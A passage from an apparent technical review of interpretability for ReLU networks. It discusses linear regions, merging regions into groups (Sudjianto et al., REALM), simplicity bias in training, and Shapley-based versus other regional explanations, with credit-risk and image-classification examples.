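Nakkiran and colleagues measured the linear share on four two-class tasks. The first was to distinguish the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The second and third used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. One was to distinguish animals from objects, and the other was to distinguish the first five classes from the last five. The fourth task used synthetic data with 100 normally distributed features and a label given by the sign of w·x + sin(w′·x), where w and w′ are perpendicular.

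The networks used ReLUs, so they were piecewise linear. The image networks had four convolutional layers followed by two layers of 2,000 units, and the network for the synthetic task had two layers of 256. The researchers trained them with plain SGD in small steps and repeated each experiment ten times. To track the linear share, they compared the network with a fixed linear classifier at successive stages of training. They counted how often each combination of network prediction, linear prediction and true class occurred in the test set, and computed the information quantities from these counts.

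At first, μ rose almost in step with the network's performance, until the network became as good as the linear classifier. The network then kept improving, but μ levelled off near I(L;Y) and stayed there even after the network had fitted every training example. Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that a network first learns something close to the best linear classifier and then retains it.

They also calculated the share for a classifier that carried as much information about the label as the linear one but made its mistakes at random. The shares at the end of the first phase were as follows.

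| Task | Best linear accuracy | Share of linear classifier | Share of random classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Animals or objects | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| First or last five classes | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Synthetic | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

(Their main text gives 0.80 and 0.31 for the first and last five classes, but the table in their appendix, followed here, is almost certainly right. At 58 per cent accuracy, a random classifier's share works out at about 0.03.)

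The linear classifiers did much better than the random ones, so the early network resembles a linear classifier in particular. But Nakkiran and colleagues' description, "almost entirely" linear, is a little strong for shares of 0.74 to 0.80. The digits result is also less striking than it looks, since a random classifier already reaches 0.52.

A network can retain its linear part and still end up mostly nonlinear, because the linear share falls if μ stays level while the network improves. On the first and last five classes, an 18-layer network reached over 90 per cent accuracy, which corresponds to at least 0.53 bits. The best linear classifier provides about 0.02 bits, so its share of that network is below 4 per cent. Small convolutional networks had shares between 68 and 72 per cent when the large network matched their performance, so some of what it learned beyond the linear part was still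 fairly simple.

For Chu and colleagues' images of coats and pullovers, the same arithmetic gives 0.36 bits for logistic regression and 0.44 for the network, so the linear share is at most 83 per cent. It could be lower, depending on whether the two models classified the same images correctly.

The measure compares only decisions, not weights. Nakkiran and colleagues claim that some linear classifier agrees with most of the early network's predictions, but they stress that the network's decision boundary need not be straight. In one small experiment, the boundary after a few hundred steps was far from straight outside the training data. A region's weights could therefore differ considerably from those of the global linear model, even in the first phase.

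### Fitting to labels or to the network's outputs

For three of the four tasks, Nakkiran and colleagues fitted the linear classifier to the true labels. For the first and last five classes, they fitted it to the network's own predictions at the end of the first phase, because several linear classifiers did about equally well on that task. The same is true of the eight points, where x2 + 0.5·x1 gets seven right, as does x2 − 0.5·x1. A network's random starting weights may affect which of several equally good classifiers it comes to resemble. Fitting to the network's predictions selects one of these classifiers, but it also gives the linear classifier an advantage over the random one, which may explain part of the gap between 0.74 and 0.02.

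The meaning of the linear model's weights depends on whether it is fitted to the true labels or to the network's outputs. Fitting to the labels finds the weighted sum of pixels that best separates coats from pullovers. These weights don't depend on the network, and the right test of the model is its accuracy. Fitting to the outputs finds the weighted sum that best imitates the network, including its mistakes. The resulting model is a surrogate, so the right test is how often it agrees with the network.

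Chu and colleagues' network classified 90.7 per cent of its 8,000 training images of coats and pullovers correctly, so the fit to its outputs and the fit to the true labels would use different labels for 744 images. If the network's mistakes were scattered at random, the two weight vectors would point in nearly the same direction. But if the network regularly mistook coats with a mosaic pattern for pullovers, as it did with one coat, the fit to its outputs could count such a pattern towards pullovers, even though the true labels would provide no basis for this.

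A lender that wants to know which borrowers default should fit a linear model to the labels. To explain how its network treats borrowers, it should instead fit the model to the network's outputs or use the network's exact weights in each linear region.

### The order in which networks learn examples

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained many copies of a network from different random starting weights and recorded what fraction of the copies classified each example correctly. For most examples, this fraction was close to 0 early on and then jumped to nearly 1, so the copies were learning the examples in much the same order. A copy rarely misclassified an example after first getting it right. The pattern held for several image datasets, including Fashion-MNIST, and for a set of text questions.

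They then compared 100 ordinary convolutional networks with 100 versions in which linear equivalents replaced all the non-linear layers. A stack of linear layers is itself a linear function, so each modified network was a global linear classifier. On pictures of small mammals, the linear networks reached an average accuracy of 0.43 and the ordinary ones 0.56. At equal accuracy, both groups had learned roughly the same images. The ordinary networks later learned images that remained hard for the linear ones.

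This fits well with the idea that networks learn a linear part early and keep it. But the same pattern appeared with two non-linear networks, when ResNet-50 first learned the images that the less accurate AlexNet could learn and then moved on to others. Linear classifiers may therefore be just one case of weaker models learning what stronger models learn first.

The common order disappeared when the labels were random and on some artificial data sets, such as points from two heavily overlapping Gaussian distributions. It also differed from the order of AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, here linear ones, and gives more weight to examples that earlier ones got wrong. The correlation between AdaBoost's order and the networks' was only 0.35 on CIFAR-10, so the order does not depend on the images alone. The linear networks were also convolutional, and a logistic regression fitted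 directly to the pixels might get different images right.

### Later tests of the simple-first pattern

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) studied which statistics of the data a network uses at each stage of training. They made an artificial version of CIFAR-10 by drawing images for each class from a Gaussian distribution that matched only the mean and covariance of the real images. For about the first 50 training steps, a network trained on these images did as well on real test images as one trained on real images. With more realistic artificial images, the match lasted for about 1,000 or 2,000 steps, depending on how realistic they were.

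Refinetti and colleagues also analysed a single artificial neuron, which always has a straight decision boundary. Let m be the difference between the two class means and S the covariance within the classes. During training, the neuron's weight vector first turns towards m and then towards S⁻¹m, which is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classic global linear model. It adjusts to finer statistics only later. The neuron is linear throughout, but the statistics it uses become more complex. Learning simple statistics first is therefore different from learning a linear function first, and Refinetti and colleagues say that neither directly implies the other.

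*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) reversed the experiment by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones. The researchers edited images of one class to have the mean and covariance of another. After 1,024 of 65,536 training steps, one type of network assigned over 40 per cent of the edited images to the class that supplied the statistics, against 10 per cent expected by chance. Later in training, the networks became much less sensitive to these statistics, and their accuracy on artificial images that matched a class only in such simple statistics often fell below chance.

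Nakkiran and colleagues measured retention on ordinary test images, on which a network can keep getting the same examples right while relying on different evidence. Global weights may therefore predict which coats the finished network will recognise without showing how it recognises them. The problem may be smaller for Fashion-MNIST, where Belrose and colleagues found very little decline, probably because means and covariances are enough to produce realistic images of such simple data.

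Later work has supported the general pattern. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) cites confirmations in image classification and text prediction, and finds the same pattern in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) reports an even earlier stage, in which a network's output doesn't depend on the input.

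The cause of simplicity bias is less settled. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a form of data compression. As training data grow, a network moves to more complex features only if the better predictions justify a more complicated model. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, warns that networks may instead prefer patterns that are common in their data, which often happen to be simple. Simplicity bias is also hard to measure. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) points out that earlier measures, including the straightness of the decision boundary, rely on carefully controlled data sets.

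### When logistic regression is enough

On some data, dividing the input space into regions does not improve a network's predictions. Sudjianto and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of 40 ReLUs on credit data from FICO's 2018 explainable machine learning competition. The data had 9,871 cases with 35 features each, and the training cases fell into 7,423 regions. They merged regions with similar weights into groups and fitted a logistic regression to the true labels in each group, with a penalty on large coefficients. In the example they show, only one group remained. They concluded that the network was needlessly complicated and that logistic regression was "sufficient to capture all the patterns".

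The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Over 100 repetitions, the mean test AUC was 0.805 for the merged models and 0.800 for the network. The merged models had an average of 1.55 groups, so at least 45 repetitions ended with a single group, but others ended with two or more. The 0.805 is therefore not quite a score for logistic regression alone. The 0.005 difference between the means is also small, given standard deviations of about 0.01. Still, the network had no advantage in AUC that its regional weights could explain.

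The regional classifiers themselves support the same conclusion. Sudjianto and colleagues applied each of the ten from the largest regions to the whole training set, and six of them ranked cases better there than in their own regions. These six had similar coefficients, so their regional explanations were close to a global one. (The cases within a region are probably also more alike, which makes them harder to rank.)

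The opposite happened with artificial data in which the classes formed two concentric rings. The classifiers from the five largest regions had AUCs between 0.74 and 0.92 within their own regions, but about 0.50 on the whole training set. No straight line can separate one ring from another inside it, so a global linear model would be useless for this data.

### Where the global model and the network disagree

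A global model that matches the network on most examples does not explain the network's decisions on the others. On coats and pullovers, the network made about 174 fewer mistakes than logistic regression, so it was right on at least that many images that logistic regression got wrong. The two therefore agreed on at most 97.1 per cent of the test set.

The global model would miss the network's entire advantage, even though agreement that high would make it look like an excellent explanation of the network. If logistic regression mistakes a coat for a pullover, its weights add up to evidence for a pullover, so they cannot explain why the network classified it as a coat. The term I(F;Y|L) measures how much the network adds in such cases, but it doesn't identify the pixels responsible.

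Equal overall performance doesn't remove the problem. The network and a logistic regression could have the same AUC on the credit data and still rank a particular applicant differently.

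## The case for groups of regions

Sudjianto and colleagues combine regions with similar weights into a *merged region* and describe it with one linear model. A merged region falls between a single region and the whole class in scale.

They consider the weights of very small regions unreliable. In their network for the FICO credit data, 98 per cent of the populated regions contained only one class. The network does apply exactly those weights in those regions, but the data provide little support for them. If a region contains only coats, for example, almost any weights will label them correctly as long as the bias is large enough.

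The opposite problem appears in a model of Californian house prices by Cheng and colleagues. The weight on house age was +0.74 in one group of districts and −0.33 in another. A global model would have to give age the same weight in both.

### How the merging works

Sudjianto and colleagues' algorithm starts from the populated regions of the training set and their regional classifiers. It has five steps.

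1. Find the centre of each region, which is the average of its training examples.
2. Link each region to the T regions with the nearest centres. T starts at about 1 per cent of the number of regions and rises until the links connect all of them.
3. Treat each region as a group of its own, and keep merging the most similar linked groups until K groups remain. Similarity is the Euclidean distance between the groups' coefficients and biases.
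4. Add any group with too few examples, for instance fewer than 30, to the nearest large group.
5. Fit a new linear or logistic regression to the true labels in each group, with a penalty on large coefficients if there are many features.

K is chosen by searching values between 1 and 20. The links keep a group together in the input space, so two distant regions cannot merge just because their weights agree. If a new input falls in a region with no training data, the algorithm uses the input as the region's centre and finds the nearest known regions.

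In the eight-point example, the two regions have their centres at (2.5, 2.5) and (−2.5, 2.5), and their weight vectors, (−1,1) and (1,1), are 2 apart. With K = 2 they stay separate. A lightly penalised logistic regression on the four points on the right then gives x1 and x2 equal and opposite weights, as the network does. With K = 1, the refit produces the global line, which ignores x1. (This leaves out step 4, since both groups are far below 30 examples.)

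Euclidean distance is a questionable measure of similarity here. The weights (−1,1) and (−3,3) give the same decision boundary if the biases are in the same proportion, but they are 2.8 apart. The algorithm would merge (−1,1) with (1,1) first, even though x1 counts for class A in one and against it in the other. Step 4 also hides real but rare patterns by merging those with fewer than 30 examples into larger groups.

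Refitting makes it possible to calculate standard errors, which the network's own weights lack. For their two concentric rings of points, Sudjianto and colleagues report the coefficients of the two largest merged regions. The weight on the second feature is 4.11 in one region (95 per cent confidence interval 2.37 to 5.86) and −3.50 in the other (−5.38 to −1.61). The intervals lie on opposite sides of zero, so the effect does reverse between the regions. But the intervals are probably too narrow, because the standard formula assumes that the groups were fixed in advance, and here the same data trained the network and shaped the groups.

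### Three kinds of borrower

The main application is a model of default on home loans. The data had a million cases with 55 features each, and about 1 per cent of the cases were defaults. Sudjianto and colleagues altered the data for confidentiality and discarded most of the non-defaults to balance the classes. Their network had two hidden layers of five ReLUs each. Its training cases fell into 62 regions, which merging reduced to three.

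| Credit quality | Training cases | Share in default | AUC within the group | AUC on all training cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 5,602 | 0.460 | 0.831 | 0.854 |
| Low | 747 | 0.904 | 0.680 | 0.584 |
| High | 219 | 0.146 | 0.987 | 0.736 |

The three logistic regressions together had a test AUC of 0.8388, compared with 0.8316 for the network. Sudjianto and colleagues conclude that most of the network's regions were redundant. (Elsewhere they give the network's test AUC as 84.29 per cent, which would make merging slightly harmful. The figures here come from their direct comparison of the two models.)

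Different variables mattered in each group. For middle-quality borrowers, they were the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. For low-quality borrowers, the most important variable was whether they were already behind on payments. For high-quality borrowers, it was whether the loan dated from before or after the financial crisis, since lenders applied stricter standards afterwards. A longer prediction horizon lowered the estimated risk for low-quality loans but raised it for high-quality ones, which Sudjianto and colleagues say agrees with credit theory. A global model could not show this reversal without an extra term.

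The AUCs are not evidence that three groups predict better than one. The middle group's model, a single logistic regression fitted to 85 per cent of the borrowers, has an AUC of 0.854 on the whole training set, compared with 0.8532 for the three models together. The small gain over the network may come from using penalised logistic regression rather than from the grouping, but the comparison includes no global model to test this.

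The argument for three groups therefore depends on the explanations, and the explanation for high-quality borrowers is based on little data. That group contains only about 32 defaults, and the regression has to estimate 55 coefficients. Its AUC of 0.987 was measured on the cases used to fit it, so some overfitting is likely.

### The cost on curved boundaries

Merging did worse on the concentric rings, where the true boundary is a circle. Over 100 repetitions, the mean test AUC fell from 0.917 for the network to 0.872 for the merged models, which had an average of 9.4 groups. On a wave that oscillates faster towards one end, the mean squared error rose from 0.049 to 0.072 with about ten groups. On Boston house prices, the error rose only slightly, from 0.0074 to 0.0079, with about four groups.

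Straight lines probably explain only part of the loss on the rings. If nine groups each covered an equal 40-degree slice, a circular boundary would bulge beyond each straight segment by at most 6 per cent of its radius. The software that generated the rings makes the inner radius 20 per cent smaller than the outer one by default, so nine well-placed segments would separate the rings nearly as well as a circle. The clustering may also place the groups badly, since it has to find those slices from the weights of hundreds of small regions.

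### REALM: groups from activation patterns

Cheng and colleagues group regions by their activation patterns instead of their weights. Their method, REALM, first trains a simpler "student" network to imitate the original "teacher" network. The student has only one hidden layer because the number of regions can grow quickly with depth. This layer has 256 ReLUs for tabular data or 512 for images. For classification, training gives a weight of 0.7 to matching the teacher's probabilities and 0.3 to matching the true labels.

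The second stage clusters the student's activation patterns. Let s_j be 1 if hidden unit j is on for input x and 0 if it is off, and let μ_kj be the value for that unit at the centre of group k. With n hidden units, the distance from x to group k is

D_k(x) = (1/n) Σ_j [1 + (ω − 1)s_j] (s_j − μ_kj)²

The constant ω is greater than 1, so a mismatch counts for more if the unit is on. The input's degree of membership in group k is

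π_k(x) = e^(−βD_k(x)) / Σ_i e^(−βD_i(x))

The method raises β during clustering until most inputs belong almost entirely to one group. Membership depends only on the activation pattern, so each group consists of whole regions of the student.

In the third stage, REALM fits one linear model, called an expert, for each group, using the true labels. The prediction for x is the average of the experts' predictions, weighted by π_k(x). For tabular data, if a group has too few examples, the method adds artificial ones near the group's average and labels them with the teacher.

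REALM also trains a *gate*, a logistic regression that predicts an input's group from its features. The gate's weights explain why an input belongs to its group, although the gate does not determine membership. OpenBox's boundary features similarly explain why an input lies in a region, but they form a long list of inequalities, whereas the gate has one weight vector per group.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on three tabular datasets and three image datasets. The tabular datasets covered hourly bicycle rentals, Californian house prices and types of forest. They used root-mean-square error, for which lower is better, for the first two and AUC for the forest data.

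| Data | Groups | Global linear model | REALM | Original network | AUC of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals (error) | 50 | 203.5 | 142.3 | 89.5 | 0.988 |
| House prices (error) | 150 | 0.830 | 0.608 | 0.515 | 0.738 |
| Forest types (AUC) | 30 | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

REALM closed 54 per cent of the gap between the global linear model and the network on rentals, 70 per cent on house prices and 45 per cent on forests. The students performed nearly as well as their teachers, scoring 90.4, 0.525 and 0.991 respectively, so almost all of the remaining gap comes from replacing many regional classifiers with a few dozen or a hundred linear models. REALM also beat an earlier grouping method, SEE-Net, on every data set. However, SEE-Net is a weak baseline on the three tabular data sets, where its interpretable version did worse than the global linear model.

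A larger number of groups also makes the whole model harder to understand. With 150 groups and eight features, the house-price model has 1,200 coefficients besides those of the gate. A single district's prediction is still easy to explain, because it depends mostly on one expert.

To check whether group membership alone accounted for most of the predictive performance, Cheng and colleagues replaced each expert with the average response or class frequencies of its group. Performance fell on all six data sets. Letting the gate choose the group and refitting the experts accordingly made little difference, with the largest loss being 1.6 per cent, on photographs of flowers. On house prices the error fell slightly, although the gate reproduced the original groups rather poorly, so at least for that data, useful groups need not follow the network's activation patterns closely.

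REALM almost matched the original network on handwritten digits. On the flowers, the student had a higher AUC than its teacher, and REALM kept part of this gain. However, its experts for images are linear in features that the student has learned, not in the pixels. For the flowers and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, these features are the strongest responses of 384 filters anywhere in the image. An expert for coats and pullovers would therefore assign weights to filters, and one could not lay these weights over a picture as Chu and colleagues did with theirs.

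Some of the image groups are easy to recognise. For the handwritten digit 1, one group has strongly slanted strokes and another has thin, upright strokes. Groups of CIFAR-10 dogs contain close-ups of heads, side views or whole bodies. These are selected examples, and the differences were less clear among the flowers.

### More groups and less stable membership

A finer division can fit the network more closely, but a small change to an input is then more likely to move it to another group, with different weights. Cheng and colleagues analyse this in an idealised case. Each group k has a vector v_k, and an input belongs to the group with the highest score v_k·x. The margin m is the difference between the two highest scores. To move an input to another group, a change must be at least as long as m divided by the largest distance between the winning group's vector and any other group's vector.

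For random disturbances, suppose that each feature receives independent normal noise with standard deviation σ and that no v_k is longer than B. The probability of a change of group is then at most

exp(−½ [m/(2σB) − √(2 log(K − 1))]²)

as long as the expression in square brackets is positive. Otherwise the formula guarantees nothing. For an input with m/(2σB) = 4, the bound is 0.16 with 10 groups and 0.70 with 150. These are upper limits, and the actual probabilities may be much lower. The calculation also keeps the margin fixed as K grows, although a finer division would often reduce it.

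More groups also leave fewer examples for each. In the same idealised setting, with K groups of equal size and p features, the smallest coefficient that the method can reliably detect from n examples is proportional to √(K log p / n). With four times as many groups, an effect has to be twice as large to be detected. This result assumes that only a few features matter in each group. REALM's experts kept nearly all of them, including all 54 for the forests, so it is at best a rough guide.

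The effect of increasing the number of groups, K, varied by dataset. On house prices and forests, performance kept improving up to 200 groups, but Cheng and colleagues chose fewer because a smaller number is easier to interpret. On bicycle rentals, the error was lowest with 10 groups, at 134.7, and rose as more were added. On CIFAR-10, performance fell steadily as groups were added. Among the image datasets, it fell most on flowers, where even 10 groups leave only about 257 training images per group for 384 features.

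Cheng and colleagues call REALM's explanations stable, but their experiments mainly show that its accuracy is stable. Over five runs, the standard deviation of the error was 4.2 on rentals and 0.022 on house prices, and the standard deviation of the AUC on forests was 0.001. Two runs can be equally accurate and still sort the examples into different groups. Testing the explanations would require comparing group memberships and weights between runs, or perturbing the inputs and counting how many change group.

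### Grouping the explanations themselves

Another approach is to explain each example separately and then look for groups among the explanations. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, did this with heat maps showing which parts of an image counted towards its class. When they clustered the maps for pictures of horses, they found several strategies. In some pictures the classifier relied on the horse and its rider, and in others on a source tag that happened to appear on many horse photographs. Averaging the maps over the whole class would have combined these strategies. The classifier was an older type and not a neural network, so the study is a precedent for grouping explanations but isn't direct evidence about linear regions.

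The result of such clustering depends on the explanations used. Amoukou and Brunel (2026) argue in *Regional Explanations* that the popular Shapley values are a poor choice for piecewise-linear models. A local Shapley value measures how much a feature contributes to one prediction. To calculate it, we reveal the features of an input one by one, in random order, while those not yet revealed vary as they do in the data, and record how much the average prediction changes at each step. The Shapley value of a feature is its average change over all possible orders.

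One test function shows the problem. It has six independent features, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and equals x1 + x2 if x6 is zero or negative and x3 + x4 if x6 is positive. For an input with a negative x6, only x1 and x2 affect the prediction directly. In half of the orders in which the features can be revealed, x3 comes before x6. The function then still has a probability of one half of being x3 + x4, so revealing x3 changes the average prediction by x3/2. In the other half, revealing x3 changes nothing. The Shapley value of x3 is therefore x3/4, and the same reasoning gives 3·x1/4 for x1. If x1 is 0.2 and x3 is 0.9, their Shapley values are 0.15 and 0.225, so x3 gets the larger value even though the function doesn't depend on it in this region.

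Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version for piecewise-linear functions with independent features and box-shaped regions. The Shapley value is a sum over all the regions, not just the input's own, so it does not recover the coefficients of that region. They say the difficulty extends to ReLU networks, whose regions usually have slanted sides, and the eight-point network is an example. The points (4,5) and (1,2) lie in the same region, where the weight on x1 is −1. If the hidden features vary as they do among the eight points, the Shapley value of x1 is −1.5 for the first point and +1.5 for the second. The average of |x1| is 2.5, so (4,5) is penalised more than average and (1,2) less.

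Whether this is an error depends on the question. Someone who does not yet know x6 has a good reason to care about x3. But Shapley values are clearly the wrong input for finding groups with similar regional weights.

Amoukou and Brunel's method, R-LOCO, measures how much worse the predictions become without a given feature. It trains one model with all the features and one without that feature, and records the difference in performance on each example. Repeating this for each feature gives each example a list of importances. The method clusters these lists and explains every member of a cluster by the cluster's average. It needs only a table of inputs and predictions, not the network.

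The researchers tested whether the features that contributed to a prediction ranked highest, excluding those that only determine the region. On the function above, R-LOCO identified 97 per cent of them, compared with 53 per cent for LIME and 41 per cent for Shapley values. On a more complicated function with interactions, the figures were 67, 44 and 44 per cent. When the researchers supplied the correct clusters for this second function, R-LOCO reached 94 per cent, so most of its errors came from clustering. The test functions have only a few regions with simple boundaries, which makes good clusters much easier to find than in most networks.

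The importances also have no sign. Amoukou and Brunel point out that their method can't separate the two halves of the function that equals x2 when x1 is positive and −x2 when it is negative, because both halves give the same squared changes. Keeping the signs of the changes would separate them, but it wouldn't help with the eight points, where the network depends on x1 only through its absolute value, so removing x1 has the same effect on both sides of zero. The regional weights on x1, −1 and +1, do distinguish the two sides.

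### Fixing only some of the units

Fixing only part of an activation pattern also defines a group of regions. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* defines a path as a connected set of hidden units. If a path includes at least one unit from every layer, its linear function is the same in every region where all of its units are on, whether the other units are on or off. In a network with ten ReLUs, a path of three units is compatible with up to 128 activation patterns.

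The paper illustrates this with a network that can be written as

y = ReLU(ReLU(x2 − x1) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 4) + 2) − 1

At the point (1,4), all three units are on and the score is 3. The path through the first inner unit has weights (−1,1), and the path through the second has weights (−1,−1). Their sum, (−2,0), is the regional weight vector. The paper's preferred explanation of the positive score uses only the first path, because the second lowers the score.

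One drawback of this preference is that the first path shows x2 supporting the positive class, even though a small change in x2 at this point does not alter the score, as the regional weight of zero implies. Setting x2 to 0 is a large enough change to turn both inner units off, and it lowers the score from 3 to 1. The regional weights imply no change and the path implies a fall of 4, so neither gives the effect of removing the feature.

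To choose a path for a real image, the method works down from the top layer, keeping the units that most raise the score of the chosen class. Changing the limit on units per layer makes the explanation broader or narrower. If the path stops before the lowest layer, all active units below that point contribute, and the weights again depend on the region.

The researchers tested the explanations on VGG-16, a large convolutional network, using photographs from ten classes. They inserted or deleted pixels, most important first, and measured the effect on the prediction. Multiplying the pixel values by the path's weights gave scores of 0.936 for insertion, where higher is better, and 0.179 for deletion, where lower is better. Using the full regional weights instead gave 0.883 and 0.215. Selecting units improved both scores, although two other methods were slightly better on deletion. In one picture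 of a fox, separate paths highlighted the eyes and an ear. In another picture, which the network mistook for a prison, the path for that answer highlighted a background that resembled bars.

Paths have the advantage of needing no refitting. A complete path's weights are an exact part of the network's calculation in many regions at once. However, the path leaves out other units, which may determine the result.

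### What refitting gives up

One objection to merging regions is that it gives up the main advantage of regional weights, which is that they are the network's own. A new model fitted to several regions has its own weights, so if it is meant to explain the network, it is a surrogate, like the models LIME fits.

The objection holds for the weights but less for the groups. In the home-lending case, the original network still assigns each borrower to one of its 62 regions, and a lookup table then gives the merged region. The division of borrowers therefore comes from the network, even though the coefficients do not. REALM's groups are one step further from the original network because they consist of the regions of a student that only imitates it.

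Both methods also fit their group models to the true labels, so the AUCs and errors do not measure how often the models' predictions match the network's. Anyone who uses group models to explain the network should report how often they match for each group, since a high average can hide a group where they match poorly.

A lender could avoid the problem by using the merged models instead of the network. Their weights would then be exact, because the lender would be using them to make the decision. This is attractive where merging doesn't reduce accuracy, as seems true of the home loans, but the lender would still need the original network to sort borrowers into groups. To remove that need, Sudjianto and colleagues build a new network with one hidden ReLU per group, start it from the group models' coefficients and train it a little further. For the home loans, this network had only three hidden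 units and a test AUC of 0.8368. On the rings, it reached 0.885, better than the merged models but below the original network's 0.917. For bicycle rentals, REALM's error was more than 50% higher than the network's, so replacing the network would make predictions much less accurate.

If the network must be kept, its exact weights can be used to check the group model. For each feature, a report can give the refitted weight alongside the range of regional weights within the group. When the eight points form a single group, the refitted weight on x1 is 0 but the regional weights are −1 and +1, which shows that the group is too large.

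## Does the extra detail come from locality?

Chu and colleagues say that regional weights are more detailed than global ones because each regional classifier has to separate only some of the coats from some of the pullovers, and that this extra detail makes the network more accurate. Training doesn't fit each regional classifier to the images in its own region, so the first claim is not easy to accept.

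### What the regions share

Training adjusts a single set of weight matrices, and every regional classifier is a product of those matrices with some of the units off. The networks that Chu and colleagues trained on images have eight units in the first hidden layer. Each unit has one weight per pixel, so its weights form an image. Every regional weight vector is a weighted sum of these eight images. If one first-layer unit switches off and no other unit changes, its image drops out of the sum and the other seven keep their coefficients. Sattelberg and colleagues likewise note that the linear functions of different regions in any ReLU network are related, because they all come from the same weights with rows removed.

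Such a network has 6,304 parameters, about as many as eight independent linear classifiers with 785 each, so it could not fit a separate classifier to each of dozens of regions.

During training, an image affects the weights of a first-layer unit only if the unit is on for that image. Training therefore fits each unit to images on one side of a flat boundary, and that side usually includes many regions. This is a coarser kind of locality than Chu and colleagues describe. For example, the two regions in the eight-point network use the same weight on x2 and differ only in the weight on x1.

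Regional classifiers can differ even though they share layers. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that the gradient generically differs between most regions. But the differences can be small. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues, 2022) measures how much they matter in image classifiers. Its measure, absolute deviation, is the area between the network's score along the straight path from one image to another and a straight line joining the scores at the two ends. Crossing many regions adds almost nothing to this area if the regions have nearly the same weights and biases. In the eight-point network, the path from (1,2) to (4,5) stays in one region and has a deviation of 0, whereas the path from (−4,5) to (4,5) crosses the bend at x1 = 0 and has a deviation of 16.

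Gamba and colleagues trained networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent noisy labels. The number of regions along a path kept growing with width. The deviation from linearity and the test error both rose for networks that overfitted the noise, then fell for the largest ones. So among these large networks, the more accurate ones had more regions but were closer to linear along the paths. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that accuracy comes from sharper differences between regions, although they compared networks with each other and not with a linear model. Sattelberg and colleagues also found that, on handwritten digits, clustering a network's regional classifiers preserved much of its performance.

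### The largest regions in the clothing networks

Chu and colleagues list the contents of the three largest regions, counted in training images, for each network constrained to have non-negative, sparse weights.

| Task | Region | Images | Accuracy of its classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat/pullover | Largest | 3,932 coats, 3,942 pullovers | 0.894 |
| Coat/pullover | Second | 32 coats, 10 pullovers | 0.905 |
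| Coat/pullover | Third | 18 coats | 0.944 |
| Boot/bag | Largest | 3,991 boots, 3,997 bags | 0.999 |
| Boot/bag | Second | 9 boots | 1.000 |
| Boot/bag | Third | 3 bags | 1.000 |

For coats and pullovers, the largest region contains 7,874 of the 8,000 training images. Its classifier therefore compares a subset that leaves out only 126 images, or 1.6 per cent.

The region's linear classifier would label the whole training set more accurately than the ordinary logistic regression that Chu and colleagues fitted to it, though they did not make this calculation. The region's classifier labels 89.4 per cent of its 7,874 images correctly, which is about 7,039 images. Even if it got the other 126 training images wrong, it would be right on 88.0 per cent of all 8,000. The logistic regression reached 84.7 per cent, so it made at least 250 more mistakes.

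The constrained network as a whole was right on 89.4 per cent of the training images, 4.7 percentage points more than logistic regression. Using the largest region's classifier everywhere would give at least 3.3 of those points. Switching between regions can therefore account directly for at most 1.4 points, less than a third of the gap. (The calculation covers only training images, since the paper does not break down the test images by region.)

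For boots and bags, the same calculation gives a lower limit of about 99.7 per cent, compared with 99.8 for logistic regression, so there is almost no gap to explain.

The calculation does not cover the ordinary networks, whose cluttered weights prompted the claim, because Chu and colleagues do not list what those networks' regions contain. The ordinary networks seem to have spread the images more evenly, since only about half of the images in the consistency test shared a region with their nearest neighbour. That would be very unlikely if one region held 98 per cent of them. Comparison within a region could therefore matter more in the ordinary network for coats and pullovers. But the finer division hardly improved its results on new images, as it got only about six more of the 6,000 test images right than the constrained network.

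### "Divide and conquer"

Chu and colleagues interpret the largest region differently. The region's classifier is much more accurate on the images in that region than constrained logistic regression is on the full training set, so they infer that those images are much easier to separate with a linear classifier. They liken the network's behaviour to a "divide and conquer" strategy, in which it sets aside a few difficult images so that one linear classifier can separate the rest better.

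This could be partly right. A few unusual images can shift a logistic regression, because confident mistakes have a high log loss. If other regions handle those images, training may find a better classifier for the remaining images. The eight points are an extreme example. The right-hand region can use x1 only because the points that would cancel its effect are in the other region.

However, the 126 images outside the region cannot make the full set much harder to separate. If we apply the best linear classifier for the 7,874 images in the region to all 8,000, at worst it misclassifies the other 126. The best linear accuracy on the full set is therefore at most 1.6 points lower than on the region.

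The 126 images might still have pulled the logistic regression away from that best classifier, but probably only modestly. In a logistic fit, each image pulls on a pixel's weight by the error in its predicted probability, which is at most 1, multiplied by the pixel's brightness. One or two first-layer units that are on in the largest region are off in the second and third regions. Since the weights are non-negative, those units switch off only for images that are fairly dark in the places they weight, and these dark pixels pull only weakly on their weights in the logistic fit.

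The comparison behind Chu and colleagues' interpretation also uses an unsuitable baseline, because each constrained logistic regression has only one non-negative weight vector, while the network has two. The largest region's classifier is 11.2 points more accurate than the better of the constrained logistic regressions, but only 4.7 points more accurate than the ordinary one. Allowing negative weights in logistic regression therefore removes more than half of the apparent advantage.

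### Lines that beat logistic regression

The eight points show how a linear classifier can beat logistic regression on the regression's own training data. The table gives three linear rules for assigning a point to class A. For each rule, the log loss is the lowest we can get by multiplying its score by a positive constant, which doesn't move the boundary.

| Rule for class A | Points correct | Average log loss |
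|---|---|---|
| x2 > 2.5 (logistic regression) | 4 of 8 | 0.52 |
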